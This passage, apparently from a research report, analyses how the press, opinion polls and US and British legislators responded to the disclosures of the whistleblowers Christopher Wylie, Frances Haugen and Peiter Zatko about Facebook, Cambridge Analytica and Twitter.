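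Taibbi was right about the planning. Techdirt's *TECHLASH 2.0* (2021), which was more sympathetic to the disclosures, also described the volume and frequency of the revelations as "well-planned". Facebook complained about the coordination, and journalists replied, according to CJR, that Facebook had also given reporters information under embargo, as nearly every large company does. In *News Outlets Race to Cover Facebook's Role in Coordinating a Coup*, the advocacy group Free Press accepted that the release had gone badly but insisted that the news was "extremely serious". Planning can explain why so many articles appeared on one Monday, but it doesn't make the documents in them less accurate.

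Others complained that the revelations contained little news. The conservative magazine National Review called the coverage a "media gang-tackle" and found the revelations "fairly mundane" compared with earlier accusations that Facebook had swung the 2016 election. From the left, Cook pointed out in *Haugen isn't really a 'Facebook whistleblower'* that former Silicon Valley employees had given similar warnings in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and that nobody had called them whistleblowers.

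In a CJR column, the investor Paul Kedrosky answered this kind of argument by saying that something heinous does not become fine because people already suspected it. The column added that many ordinary readers could have missed the earlier reports. One of Valderrama Barragán's interviewees gave a better answer, saying that researchers and campaigners had suspected many of these harms for years but could not prove them because the platforms released so little information. The documents gave them proof, both of the harms and of how much Facebook already knew. The people in the documentary, unlike Haugen, offered warnings without documents to support them.

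The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) criticised the coverage, concluding that the press considered Facebook unsafe because it carried too much content that journalists and politicians disliked. Some of the same outlets attacked Facebook both for removing posts at the request of the Vietnamese government and for failing to remove enough posts at home. Reason's conclusion seems a fair description of some articles on misinformation, but it is less fair to Haugen, who told the Senate that the main problem was how Facebook's algorithms and design choices spread posts. Her distinction between spreading a post and allowing it is hard to convey in a headline, and several Republicans didn't accept it.

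The hardest criticism to answer came from people who took the documents seriously. In *The Facebook Papers and media strategy*, Ingram quoted his colleague Jon Allsop, who contrasted the overlapping articles with the work of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, whose members coordinate to avoid duplication. Ingram also reported that Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, said he looked forward to the next 3,000-word article based on "one slide title and two quotes" from an unreleased 40-slide presentation.

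Kantrowitz (2021), whose newsletter had joined the group two days earlier, soon made the same point in *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents. Let's dissolve it*. He argued that the documents were too important to the public to stay in a folder that only journalists could open. Harvard later put the documents in an online archive called FBarchive, but by then most readers had formed their opinion from the articles.

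### Wylie and the "psychological warfare tool"

The Observer introduced Wylie in March 2018 under a first-person headline, *'I made Steve Bannon's psychological warfare tool'*. Cadwalladr profiled him as the young data scientist whose ideas had led to Cambridge Analytica. He was therefore a culprit as well as a witness, unlike Haugen and Zatko, who described other people's decisions. Cadwalladr presented Wylie's choice to speak, at serious legal risk, as a matter of conscience.

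Stories of remorse tend to overstate what is being confessed, because a man who regrets building a weapon is more interesting if the weapon worked. The headline implied that the personality models were powerful, but Wylie's documents mainly showed that the firm had obtained the data. An article could correctly report that tens of millions of profiles had been harvested and still leave readers with an exaggerated idea of what the firm had done with them.

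Critics focused on this gap. In *Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook is straight from Obama's playbook*, published in the conservative British magazine the Spectator, Gray wrote that people who disliked Trump or Brexit shared each new Cadwalladr article and shrieked. He described Wylie as a pink-haired "data science nerd" out of central casting. On the left, Truthdig's *Pro-War Press, Not Cambridge Analytica, Is the Real Scandal* argued that the story contained a lot of anti-Russian propaganda and little proof that the company had substantially influenced the 2016 election. Both critics resented attributing Trump's victory to manipulation, though their politics were very different.

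Wylie's appearance made him recognizable and also easy to mock. The press portrayed Haugen much more conventionally. It is unclear whether this helped her with Republicans, because no evidence separates the effect of her manner from that of her subject. Republicans would have found Wylie's story about Trump's consultants difficult whoever told it. When Wylie published a book in 2019, Fair Observer's *Superhero Culture and Cambridge Analytica* (2019) called him an "ephemeral star of hip media" and complained that the press's obsession with celebrity was getting in the way of what he had to say.

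The New Statesman argued that Facebook could have presented itself to journalists as the victim of a rogue company that had broken a promise to delete data. Mark Zuckerberg more or less tried this, but he stayed silent for the first four days of the scandal, and the media had already settled on their own version.

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of how the American or British press covered Wylie or the Cambridge Analytica revelations, though research exists for other countries. *African Elections as a Testing Ground* (Ekdale and Tully, 2019) compares two Nigerian and two Kenyan newspapers, because Cambridge Analytica had worked on presidential campaigns in both countries. It describes the original British and American reporting as focused on data privacy, unethical campaigning on social media and foreign involvement in elections, but this description is background and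 not a finding of the study.

*How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* found 31 articles in the Nigerian newspapers and 74 in the Kenyan ones. None added any detail about the firm's activities to what foreign reporters had already published. The Nigerian papers quickly turned the scandal into a dispute between the two main parties, one of which had a candidate the firm had tried to help. The Kenyan papers, which had been writing about the firm since May 2017, discussed what the scandal meant for the country's democracy. Since both countries' papers relied on the same foreign reports, the difference suggests that domestic politics affects the framing at least as much as the evidence does. *A Comparative Analysis in Indonesia and Malaysia of the Media Coverage* (Intan JK, 2022) made a similar comparison with 545 articles from those two countries.

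It is also uncertain how far Wylie changed the tone of technology reporting. According to USC Annenberg, the journalist Kara Swisher was already saying in December 2016 that reporters would have to be tougher and "stop being quite as cooperative". In *Techlash or tech change?*, Helles and Lomborg (2024) found that Danish coverage of Zuckerberg and Facebook had been changing for years before the scandal. This fits Swisher's remark, though American coverage may have developed differently. Wylie probably gave an increasingly suspicious press a very good example, which the Guardian's 2015 article had failed to do.

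### Zatko in Elon Musk's story

Zatko's complaint was about security, and so were the headlines of the two outlets that first published it. According to Weiss-Blatt's *The Emerging Tech PR Template for Attacking Whistleblowers* (2022), the Washington Post's headline was that Twitter had buried "egregious deficiencies", and CNN's referred to "reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies". The headline of AllSides' summary of that day's coverage, *Whistleblower Says Twitter Has 'Egregious' Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2022), didn't mention Musk either.

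Other outlets led with Musk on the same day. Fortune (2022) said the allegations about automated accounts were possibly the most damning for Twitter's future, because they gave Musk "a huge helping hand" in court. Also in Fortune, *Why Elon Musk's decision to skip due diligence on Twitter* (Carpenter, 2022) used the complaint to show how rash Musk had been to buy the company without inspecting it first. On the right, The Daily Wire's headline for *Former Twitter Executive Blows Whistle, Makes Explosive Claim* called the claim "central" to the acquisition. Poynter quoted a CNN article on which other parts of the disclosure Musk's lawyers might try to use. When Zatko testified three weeks later, *Whistleblower Zatko trashed Twitter in Congress* (Hetzner, 2022) still asked whether Zatko had helped Musk.

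Zatko's complaint mostly didn't support Musk's argument about spam. Musk wanted to leave the deal to buy Twitter on the ground that the company had understated how many of its accounts were spam or automated. Twitter's estimate of under 5% applied only to what it called monetizable daily active users, roughly the people to whom it could show advertising. Musk claimed that this group contained too many automated accounts, but Zatko thought the estimate was correct, as the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, cited by CJR, pointed out. Zatko objected that Twitter said nothing about the automated accounts outside the group. According to CJR, the financial experts whom the Financial Times surveyed also doubted that the testimony would help Musk's case much. The articles that led with spam therefore emphasised one of the less useful parts of the complaint, even for readers who cared only about the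 deal.

The focus on Musk is easy to understand. A trial over his $44 billion deal to buy Twitter was due to begin in October, and far more people had an opinion about him than about access to Twitter's servers. Musk also kept making news. In early September he argued that Twitter had broken the agreement by paying Zatko $7 million in severance without telling him. Twitter's shareholders then voted to accept Musk's offer on the day Zatko testified to the Senate, so the two stories competed for front-page space.

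The connection also raised doubts about Zatko's motives. Before he testified, the writer Ian Bogost used the affair to argue that whistleblowers, once underdogs, had become "corporate-espionage influencers" who put attention and material gain first (quoted in American University, 2022). Zatko told the senators that he was not acting out of spite or malice.

Accounts differ on how much attention was left for the security claims. Weiss-Blatt wrote that reports about Zatko had dominated a day's technology news. Pirate Wires' *The Twitter Whistleblower Everyone's Ignoring* later argued that his report "fell completely flat" among journalists on Twitter, compared with the discussion of Musk's purchase and of the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave to selected writers after he took over. Both could be true, since a story can dominate the news for one day and then disappear. Apparently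 nobody has published a count of how many headlines from August and September 2022 mentioned Musk and how many mentioned foreign agents, though it would be fairly simple to do.

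## What opinion polls found

Coverage of Haugen peaked in early October 2021, and several polling firms surveyed the public within days. These surveys are better evidence of how ordinary Americans responded than the impressions of reporters at a hearing. They measured attention, belief and support for action reasonably well, but they reveal much less about what people thought of Haugen, because most of the questions were about Facebook.

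### Who had heard about the disclosures

The most detailed survey is Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021). From 8 to 12 October, starting three days after Haugen testified, the firm questioned 2,200 American adults online. It described four recent events and asked how much people had "seen, read, or heard" about each. On the testimony of "a whistleblower who formerly worked for Facebook", 21% had heard a lot, 36% had heard some and a quarter had heard nothing. Only 12% had heard a lot about the Wall Street Journal's report on Instagram and teenagers, and 31% had heard some.

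The hearing seems to have reached many people who had missed the Journal's article. The comparison is a little unfair to the newspaper, since its article was almost a month old by then and some people may have forgotten it. Some respondents probably also overstated what they knew. About 40% said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about a Facebook executive disputing the Journal's account before a Senate committee in September. Nearly as many said this as had heard of the article itself, and it's hard to believe that so many people followed that testimony.

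Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard a lot about Haugen's testimony, by 28% to 17%. The gap was narrower, at 65% to 57%, counting those who had heard "some" as well. Age made a bigger difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 72% had heard a lot or some, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 34.

The nearest equivalent for Wylie is a survey of 577 registered voters from 23 to 25 March 2018, about a week after his story came out. Public Policy Polling conducted it for the Factual Democracy Project, an advocacy group. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Facebook Popularity Tanking. And People Don't Like Zuckerberg Much Either*, 58% had heard about Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook data. The figure for Haugen's testimony is almost the same, but registered voters tend to follow the news more than other adults, so the two stories may not have been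 equally well known.

### Whether people believed Haugen

Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021) reports that 59% of Americans and 64% of Canadians thought Haugen's claims about Facebook were true, based on a web survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,545 Canadians from 8 to 10 October. Statista, apparently using the same poll, puts the share who did not believe her at 17% in the United States and 10% in Canada. That leaves about a quarter of respondents in each country with no firm view.

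These figures cover all of Haugen's claims at once, although some claims were much easier to accept than others. In the same survey, 82% of Americans agreed that Facebook can be harmful to children and teenagers who use it, and 79% agreed that it contributes to misinformation. So at least 23% of Americans thought Facebook could harm children but did not say that Haugen's claims were true. Some of them had probably never heard of her. Others may have believed the harm was real but doubted that Facebook's leaders had known about it and hidden it, the part of her account that depended most on the documents.

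Many people had also made up their minds before Haugen spoke publicly. Gallup and the Knight Foundation surveyed 10,226 American adults between 30 July and 26 August 2021, just before the Facebook Files began. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Survey* that 90% agreed that social media makes it easier to spread misinformation, extreme views and harassment, and 62% thought elected officials paid too little attention to technology companies. Hendrix concluded that Americans "did not need to see such evidence" to know that something was wrong. If so, Leger's 59% partly measures how well Haugen's claims matched what people already thought. It is also a national total, so it can't show whether Democrats believed her more readily than Republicans.

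### Why the polls rated Facebook and not the whistleblowers

Polls that asked whether people liked or trusted Haugen herself are hard to find. For its *October 2021 Omnibus External Topline* (2021), Echelon Insights surveyed 1,098 registered voters from 15 to 19 October and asked for their opinion of groups and individuals "who have been in the news lately". The list consisted of the two parties and six politicians, and did not include Haugen.

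Pollsters had sensible reasons to leave Haugen out of their questions. Few people would have recognised the name of a former product manager who had been in public view for two weeks. In the Echelon survey, 29% had never heard of Joe Manchin and 39% had never heard of Kyrsten Sinema, even though these two Democratic senators' votes could decide the fate of President Biden's spending plans. In a 2018 Public Policy Polling survey, 69% had no opinion of Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second most senior executive, and 41% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg. Morning Consult avoided the problem by describing Haugen's job instead of naming her. Pollsters also like to repeat old questions so that they can compare answers over time, and they had old questions about Facebook but none about Haugen. Their clients probably cared more about a company or a law than about one former employee.

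Many polls that people cite as evidence of support for the whistleblowers are evidence of dislike of Facebook, and people can dislike Facebook without supporting the whistleblowers. One example is a poll that SSRS conducted for CNN. SSRS questioned 1,004 adults from 1 to 4 November 2021, according to *66% Don't Trust Big Tech, 76% Say Facebook Makes Society Worse* (2021), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. Edwards-Levy and Agiesta reported in CNN's *Three out of four adults think Facebook is making society worse* that 76% thought Facebook made American society worse and 11% thought it made society better. Even among people who used Facebook several times a week, the split was 70% to 14%.

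Republicans were more hostile to Facebook than Democrats were. The Hill's *3 in 4 say Facebook is making society worse* reported that 82% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats answered "worse". Of all the respondents who gave that answer, 55% mainly blamed the way some people use Facebook and 45% the way Facebook itself is run. Deseret News (2021) reported that 44% of all Republicans and 27% of all Democrats said both that Facebook made society worse and that the company was more at fault than its users.

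Haugen had argued that the company's design choices were the problem. A month after her testimony, only about a third of Americans held both views her argument required. Democrats had followed her more closely than Republicans but were less likely to hold both. In the Gallup and Knight survey, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about privacy, free expression and the size of technology companies, while Democrats were more concerned about misinformation, bullying and hate speech. A Republican could tell CNN that Facebook made society worse because it removed too many conservative posts, and a Democrat could say the same because it removed too few false ones. The difference between the parties therefore does not show that Republicans were her strongest supporters.

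Angus Reid Institute's *Un-liking Facebook* (2018) offers some indirect evidence of how the public saw Wylie himself. It found that party allegiance made little difference to how Canadian users reacted to his story, although his work with the Liberal Party of Canada might have made supporters of other parties suspicious of him. Americans could well have reacted differently, since the story concerned their own president's campaign.

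### How far trust in Facebook fell in 2018

The most dramatic poll result of 2018 came from the Ponemon Institute, a research group in Michigan that had been asking Americans since 2011 whether they believed Facebook was committed to protecting the privacy of their personal information. *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (Lee, 2018) reported that 67% said yes in 2011, 79% in 2017 and 27% after the Cambridge Analytica revelations. The figure rose one point after Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April.

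Other surveys found nothing like the 52-point fall in a year that Ponemon reported. In the Public Policy Polling survey, the share with a favourable opinion of Facebook fell 7 points, from 37% the previous September to 30%, while the unfavourable share rose from 36% to 48%. The questions differed, and a scandal about data could make people stop trusting Facebook with their data while still liking it. Ponemon is probably right about the direction, but its 79% for 2017 looks surprisingly high for a company that only 37% of voters viewed favourably that autumn.

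TheWrap's *Consumer Trust in Facebook Nosedives After Cambridge Analytica Scandal* reported a poll for Reuters in which 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey US privacy laws, compared with 47% for Yahoo, 60% for Microsoft, 62% for Google and 66% for Amazon. Facebook ranked below all four rivals, including Yahoo, which had suffered large data breaches of its own. The poll measured trust only once, so it can't support the headline's claim that trust fell sharply.

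But Facebook may have ranked below them before the scandal too, as it did in Canada. The Angus Reid Institute surveyed Canadians at the beginning of March 2018, before Wylie's disclosure, and again on about 22 March, after it. Facebook was already the least liked of five large technology companies in the first survey. In the second, 38% of Canadians said their opinion of it had worsened in the past month, and 4% said it had improved. Yet its ratings had worsened only slightly between the two surveys, and the institute described them as "largely unchanged".

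The two waves are much better evidence of change than the 38%, because people can say their opinion has worsened just to express disapproval. Those who already disliked Facebook could say it as sincerely as anyone else. The same caution applies to other polls that ask people how a scandal has affected them.

### Support for regulation

Support for government regulation also rose in 2018. Ponemon found that 54% of respondents wanted the government to regulate Facebook and other internet platforms to protect privacy, up from 40% in 2017. In the Reuters poll, 46% wanted more regulation of how companies handle private data and 17% wanted less.

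Results were similar in October 2021, when Morning Consult asked, "Do you support or oppose government regulation of social media companies?" It found that 52% supported regulation, 29% opposed it and the rest were undecided. About two-thirds of Biden voters were in favour. Trump voters were more divided, but more of them supported regulation (46%) than opposed it (39%). Independents were less supportive than either Democrats or Republicans, at 42%, mainly because 28% of them had no opinion.

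More people supported particular measures than supported regulation in general. Morning Consult's *Facebook’s Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021) reported that 77% wanted Congress to strengthen protections for children on social media, and 68% supported requiring Facebook to publish its internal research, the kind of material Haugen had copied. It also found that 64% wanted companies to be at least somewhat liable for what their users do, which would weaken Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for users' posts. None of these questions mentioned drawbacks. Support for "more and stronger protections for children" might have been lower if the question had mentioned checking every user's age.

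The popularity of child protection fits the campaigners' judgement that teenagers were the best theme for winning over both parties. But in the same poll, as many people were very concerned about social media's use for violent extremism and sex and drug trafficking as about its influence on the well-being of children and teenagers (58% each). Public indifference therefore doesn't seem to explain why, as Wong noted, the Journal's story on trafficking got no congressional hearing. However, the question didn't say where the trafficking took place, and people may have pictured it in the United States.

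Democrats and Republicans differed most on questions about who controls what people see. Similar shares of Democrats (62%) and Republicans (58%) said Facebook did not do enough to protect its users. Morning Consult also asked how much of a role social media companies should have in deciding which posts and news stories people see, and 38% of Republicans said none at all, compared with 16% of Democrats. By the definitions used here, the public's reception of Haugen was fairly bipartisan on whether Facebook had a problem and more polarized on what to do about content.

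### The questions that Morning Consult asked twice

Morning Consult asked the same people the question about regulation twice. If the published tables follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents read the four descriptions of recent events and rated the platforms again between their two answers. Support for regulation rose from 52% to 54%, but the poll can't establish that learning about the disclosures caused the increase.

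Every respondent read the descriptions, so there is no comparison group to show how the answers would have shifted without them. A message test, such as the one that measured the effect of attacks on Haugen, avoids this problem by showing different material to randomly chosen groups. The descriptions could also have moved opinion in different directions. One presented Facebook's defence of Instagram, and another was about the six-hour outage on 4 October.

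The tables show how many people changed their answers. Of the 1,152 who first supported regulation, 50 opposed it a few questions later. Of the 646 who first opposed it, 66 later supported it. Including those who moved into or out of "don't know", the net gain for regulation was 40 people out of 2,200. Because so many people switched in both directions, much of the movement probably came from slightly inconsistent answers to a question they had not thought about much.

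Morning Consult also repeated its platform ratings, which provide a rough check. Unfavourable views of Facebook rose from 36% to 39%, and of Instagram from 23% to 27%. Unfavourable views of Snapchat, which had no part in the disclosures, rose from 26% to 27%. Between the two ratings, respondents went through a list of seven worries about social media as well as the news items, which could have made them a little more critical of any platform. Instagram's rating worsened by about two points more than Snapchat's, which might be a very small effect of the news items.

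### Whether support lasted

The polls from autumn 2021 roughly agreed. In Leger's survey, 52% of Americans thought the government should regulate Facebook, break it up or do both. In a CNN poll quoted by the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2021) in *Saturday subscribers-only thread*, 53% wanted more federal regulation of Facebook, 11% wanted less and 35% wanted no change.

Half a year later, Pew Research Center's *More tech regulation seen less favorably in U.S* (2022) reported that 44% of 5,074 adults surveyed from 25 April to 1 May 2022 wanted more regulation of major technology companies, down from 56% in April 2021. The share who wanted less had roughly doubled, to one in five. The change was greatest on the right. Among conservative Republicans, support for more regulation fell from 59% to 35%, and the share who wanted less rose from 11% to 36%.

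| When | Poll | What people were asked about | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Pew Research Center | More regulation of major technology companies | 56% |
| 8–10 October 2021 | Leger | Regulating Facebook, breaking it up, or both | 52% |
| 8–12 October 2021 | Morning Consult | Government regulation of social media companies | 52% |
| 1–4 November 2021 | CNN and SSRS | More federal regulation of Facebook | 53% |
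| 25 April–1 May 2022 | Pew Research Center | More regulation of major technology companies | 44% |

Only the first and last rows use the same question, so the table can't be read as a steady decline. Haugen's disclosures fell between Pew's two surveys. They could have raised support for a few months before it fell again, or made no difference. Pew's figures do rule out the possibility that her disclosures produced a lasting rise in support for regulating technology companies as a group.

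Something else evidently changed conservatives' minds. In April 2021, Facebook and Twitter had recently suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and many conservatives wanted someone to restrain the companies. Their anger may have cooled by the following year. Twitter also agreed to be sold to Elon Musk on the day Pew's second survey began, which could have persuaded some conservatives that a new owner would do more for them than a regulator. Both explanations are guesses based on the timing. A change of president can't be the reason, because Joe Biden was in office for both surveys.

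According to Axios' *Regulation nation* (2022), support for stricter regulation of Big Tech rose between 2018 and 2022, from 27% to 39% among Democrats and from 23% to 31% among Republicans. This seems to contradict Pew, but they can both be right if support rose from 2018 until the spring of 2021 and then lost part of the gain, since a survey that compares only 2018 with 2022 would miss the peak. In Axios' figures, the gap between the parties also grew, from 4 points to 8, which fits Pew's finding that Republicans moved most.

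Axios published these results ten weeks after the Zatko complaint became public, and none of the surveys here comes closer to his case. The results cover large technology companies in general over four years, so they don't measure what the public thought of Zatko or Twitter's security.

### #DeleteFacebook and what users did

In the week after Wylie's story, the hashtag #DeleteFacebook trended on Twitter, and TheWrap reported that Musk was deleting the Facebook pages of Tesla and SpaceX. Surveys suggested that many ordinary users would make some change but few would leave Facebook. The Angus Reid Institute found that 73% of Canadian users planned to do something. For 41%, this meant only checking or changing their privacy settings. Another 23% said they would use Facebook less, 6% that they would take a break and 4% that they would delete their accounts. In the Public Policy Polling survey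 of American voters, 12% said they would delete their accounts and 36% that they would use Facebook less.

Facebook users sounded less determined to change their habits in Ponemon's survey, where 45% said the scandal was unlikely to affect how they used the site and another 15% said it would have no impact.

Consumer Reports (2019) found in nationally representative surveys from May 2018 and January 2019 that one in ten American account holders had stopped using Facebook after learning about Cambridge Analytica or a later scandal. That is close to the share who had said they would leave, so the common account that people threatened to quit but didn't seems too simple. More than seven in ten said they had changed their behaviour online in some way. But the figures are self-reported and cover several scandals over most of a year, and stopping use is easier to reverse than deleting an account.

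The departures are hard to see over a longer period. In March 2018, 67% of voters in the Public Policy Polling survey said they had a Facebook account. In October 2021, after Haugen's disclosures as well, 69% of voters in the Echelon survey said they used Facebook. Because different firms ran the polls, comparing them can't measure a change of a few points, and neither figure measures time spent on the site. A mass exodus would probably have shown up, though, and there is no sign of one.

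Part of the reason may be that the people most ready to leave were those who used Facebook least. In the Canadian survey, 26% of people who used Facebook once a week or less planned to delete or suspend their accounts, compared with 5% of daily users. Their leaving would make the least difference to them and to Facebook. Heavier users found it harder to leave because they used the site to keep up with other people. One woman near Milwaukee told Consumer Reports that she always threatened to delete her account but never did, because it was easier to look at her relatives' pages than to email them photographs.

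Leger found the same mixed feelings three years later. Most Americans thought Facebook could harm children and spread misinformation, but 75% also said it let them stay connected with loved ones, and only 27% said it made their own quality of life worse. In Morning Consult's poll that week, 57% had a favourable opinion of Facebook, even though 60% thought it didn't do enough to protect its users. People who believed Haugen's testimony could still have a good reason to use Facebook, so continued use is poor evidence that people disbelieved her or didn't care.

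## How Democrats and Republicans in Congress responded

Each of the three disclosures related to an existing dispute in Congress. Wylie's evidence concerned a firm that had worked for the sitting president's campaign. Haugen and Zatko came from companies that many Republicans accused of censoring conservatives. Both parties nevertheless welcomed Haugen and Zatko warmly. Republicans seem to have been cooler towards Wylie, though there is less evidence about his hearing.

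### Wylie and the president's party

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2018, so they decided who would testify in public. In April, Democrats from two House committees interviewed Wylie in private. Ryan wrote in *Christopher Wylie warns Congress of “resegregation of society that’s catalyzed by algorithms”*, an article for the liberal group Media Matters, that the Republican majority had refused to allow an open hearing. With midterm elections approaching, the Democrats wanted to keep attention on Russian interference in the 2016 election and on whether Trump's campaign had been involved.

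The Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Charles Grassley, heard Christopher Wylie publicly on 16 May 2018. In *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, Grassley (2018) treated Cambridge Analytica as an example of a general problem with data. He pointed out that advertisers and campaigns had collected data for years, and asked how Congress could make this more transparent while preserving a market that encouraged innovation. The committee's senior Democrat, Feinstein (2018), focused on the election that Trump had won. In *Prepared Statement by Senator Dianne Feinstein of California*, she spoke of efforts to use Facebook data to influence American elections and listed six governments that had opened investigations.

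Wylie had written his statement with both parties in mind. He quoted Ronald Reagan and said that he was not there to point fingers and that the firm's conduct did not necessarily reflect on its clients. He also described how Facebook had deleted his accounts, which he said raised a question for "Republicans and Democrats alike" about companies that can remove people who dissent. Republicans made much the same complaint when Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump in 2021.

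But in the same statement, Wylie accused Bannon of building "an arsenal of informational weapons" to use on Americans. He repeated his allegation about efforts to discourage Black voters and spent ten paragraphs on Russia. He also quoted the head of SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, comparing Trump's use of Muslims as an enemy with Hitler's use of the Jews. A Republican senator could hardly have endorsed all of this in May 2018 without turning against the president.

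Democrats could embrace Christopher Wylie's account of Cambridge Analytica more easily than Republicans could. Carson reported that Kamala Harris, then a senator from California, compared Facebook's tracking to a stranger following someone down the street all day. Wylie agreed with her that the government should write rules, and cited food, cars and airlines as industries it already regulated.

Another witness, Eitan Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, gave the committee reasons to doubt Wylie. He testified that persuading voters is much harder than getting them to turn out, and that predictions of who can be persuaded are often wrong. Even algorithms that try to predict whether a voter is Black or Hispanic are wrong about 20% of the time, he said. He didn't believe the Facebook data would have been effective in swaying votes. This was a serious objection to the most dramatic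 part of Wylie's story, but according to Carson the committee showed little interest in Hersh or in the third witness, Mark Jamison, a visiting scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute.

Trump's involvement probably explains most of the Republicans' reserve. Timing is another explanation, since Republican senators became much angrier with technology companies between 2018 and 2021 and might have received Wylie more warmly if he had come forward three years later with the same evidence. Ted Cruz's response to Haugen fits either explanation. His presidential campaign had been a client of Cambridge Analytica, yet in 2021 he questioned her sympathetically about a disclosure that embarrassed Facebook and not his party.

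### The British committee

Wylie had an easier audience in London, where he gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport on 27 March 2018. The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, and the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, both belonged to the governing Conservative Party. Wylie recalled with some satisfaction that, after Facebook banned him, Hancock told Parliament the ban was "outrageous".

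British politicians had their own reason to divide over Wylie, because he also alleged that the official campaign to leave the European Union had broken spending limits. But Brexit split the Conservatives internally as well as from Labour, so an MP could welcome Wylie's evidence without attacking his or her own party, which a Republican senator could not have done.

The committee began investigating "fake news" in 2017, before Wylie was publicly known, and later questioned Brittany Kaiser and Facebook's chief technology officer. Its final report, published in February 2019, called for an independent regulator. The committee's Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party members had to agree on one set of recommendations, whereas US senators can praise a witness at a hearing and then go back to promoting their own separate bills.

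### Haugen and an investigation already under way

Democrats and Republicans worked together on Haugen's hearing from the start. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the subcommittee that held it. They had written to Mark Zuckerberg together in August 2021 to ask about children's safety on Instagram, so Haugen was confirming what both already suspected. *Blackburn & Blumenthal to Hold Hearing With Facebook Whistleblower* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2021) announced the hearing on 28 September, five days before the public learned Haugen's name, and in it Blackburn thanked the whistleblower. On 30 September the subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, who said that the leaked research was "not a bombshell".

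The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the official record of the hearing, shows seven Democrats and nine Republicans questioning Frances Haugen. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called her "a 21st Century American hero". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, thanked her for coming forward in a way that aimed at positive change, which he said was "not always what happens". Nobody asked whether she had been entitled to copy the documents. When a Facebook spokesman wrote during the hearing that she had no direct knowledge of child safety, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, read the message aloud and invited him to testify under oath.

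The senators believed Haugen so readily that she had to supply most of the caveats herself. She said repeatedly that she had not worked on children's issues and knew only what she had read. Cruz asked her to confirm that 13% of British users and 6% of American users had traced a desire to kill themselves to Instagram, omitting that those percentages applied only to teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts. Haugen replied that this accurately described the documents she had seen, and he then asked whether any context could make the figures less horrifying. He did not ask how many teenagers the researchers had surveyed, as a sceptical senator would have done.

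The two parties sometimes used the same evidence. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, described a test in which the Technology Transparency Project, a watchdog group, submitted advertisements aimed at users aged 13 to 17. One promoted a party where teenagers would take prescription drugs, and another gave a tip for becoming more anorexic. Facebook approved the advertisements for an audience of up to 9.1 million, but the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. Markey raised similar findings minutes later, thanked Lee for his questions and said he had written to Facebook about the discrepancy.

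Senators differed more on subjects other than children. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked why Facebook had switched off its safeguards against misinformation after the 2020 election. She also wanted Facebook to follow YouTube, which had just said it would ban all misinformation about vaccines. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, spent much of her time on Facebook's part in violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. One of her constituents had warned the company about this in 2018. Violence abroad did not get its own hearing, as Wong noted, but it got some attention in this one.

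Cruz named political censorship as his second major concern about Facebook, after the targeting of children. Haugen didn't say whether she thought Facebook censored conservatives, but she favoured showing posts in chronological order, so that computers would not decide what people focused on, and making users open a link before sharing it. Neither change requires anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable. This probably helped her with Republicans, because they could support her proposals without agreeing to have more posts taken down. John Thune and Cynthia Lummis, both Republicans, also said any law would have to respect free speech, but Cruz was the only senator to press her on censorship.

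Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked whether Facebook gave a platform to the leaders of China and Iran and to the Taliban. Haugen said her last team had tracked Chinese surveillance and Iranian espionage on the site, and that Facebook had too few people doing this work. Blumenthal, a Democrat, shared Sullivan's interest and immediately suggested another hearing on the subject.

### Counting the questions put to Zatko

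Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee in 2022, and Grassley, by then its senior Republican, sent a joint letter to Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, the day before Zatko testified. They asked him to answer Zatko's allegations. Agrawal had declined to appear, saying that doing so could jeopardize the company's litigation with Elon Musk.

Durbin opened the hearing by acknowledging the main disagreement. He wanted Twitter to do far more about hate speech and conspiracy theories, while Republicans thought the company censored them. He asked his colleagues to look for common ground on security. Eight senators from each party asked questions (Hendrix, 2022).

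| Topic raised | Democrats (of 8) | Republicans (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to data, logging, deletion and other security practices | 5 | 5 |
| Foreign governments and their agents | 5 | 6 |
| Regulators, penalties or new laws | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation or hate speech | 2 | 1 |
| Political bias or censorship | 0 | 4 |
| Children's safety | 0 | 2 |

Each row of the table counts the senators who, during the questioning, asked about its topic or spoke about it for more than a sentence, so a senator can appear in several rows. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, appears in every row except censorship because he moved quickly from Chinese hacking to propaganda, age limits and possible laws. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, appears only in the row on regulators because he mentioned foreign interference and the removal of posts in one sentence each. The misinformation row covers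 complaints that false or hateful posts spread too easily, and the censorship row includes questions about political motives for removing posts.

The count leaves out the opening statements. Including them would add Grassley to the row on regulators and Durbin to the one on misinformation. Some senators were hard to classify. Blumenthal, for example, asked whether Twitter had endangered national security but didn't ask about any foreign government, so he is not in the second row. Moving one senator changes a figure by one, which matters little for the first two rows and more for the last three.

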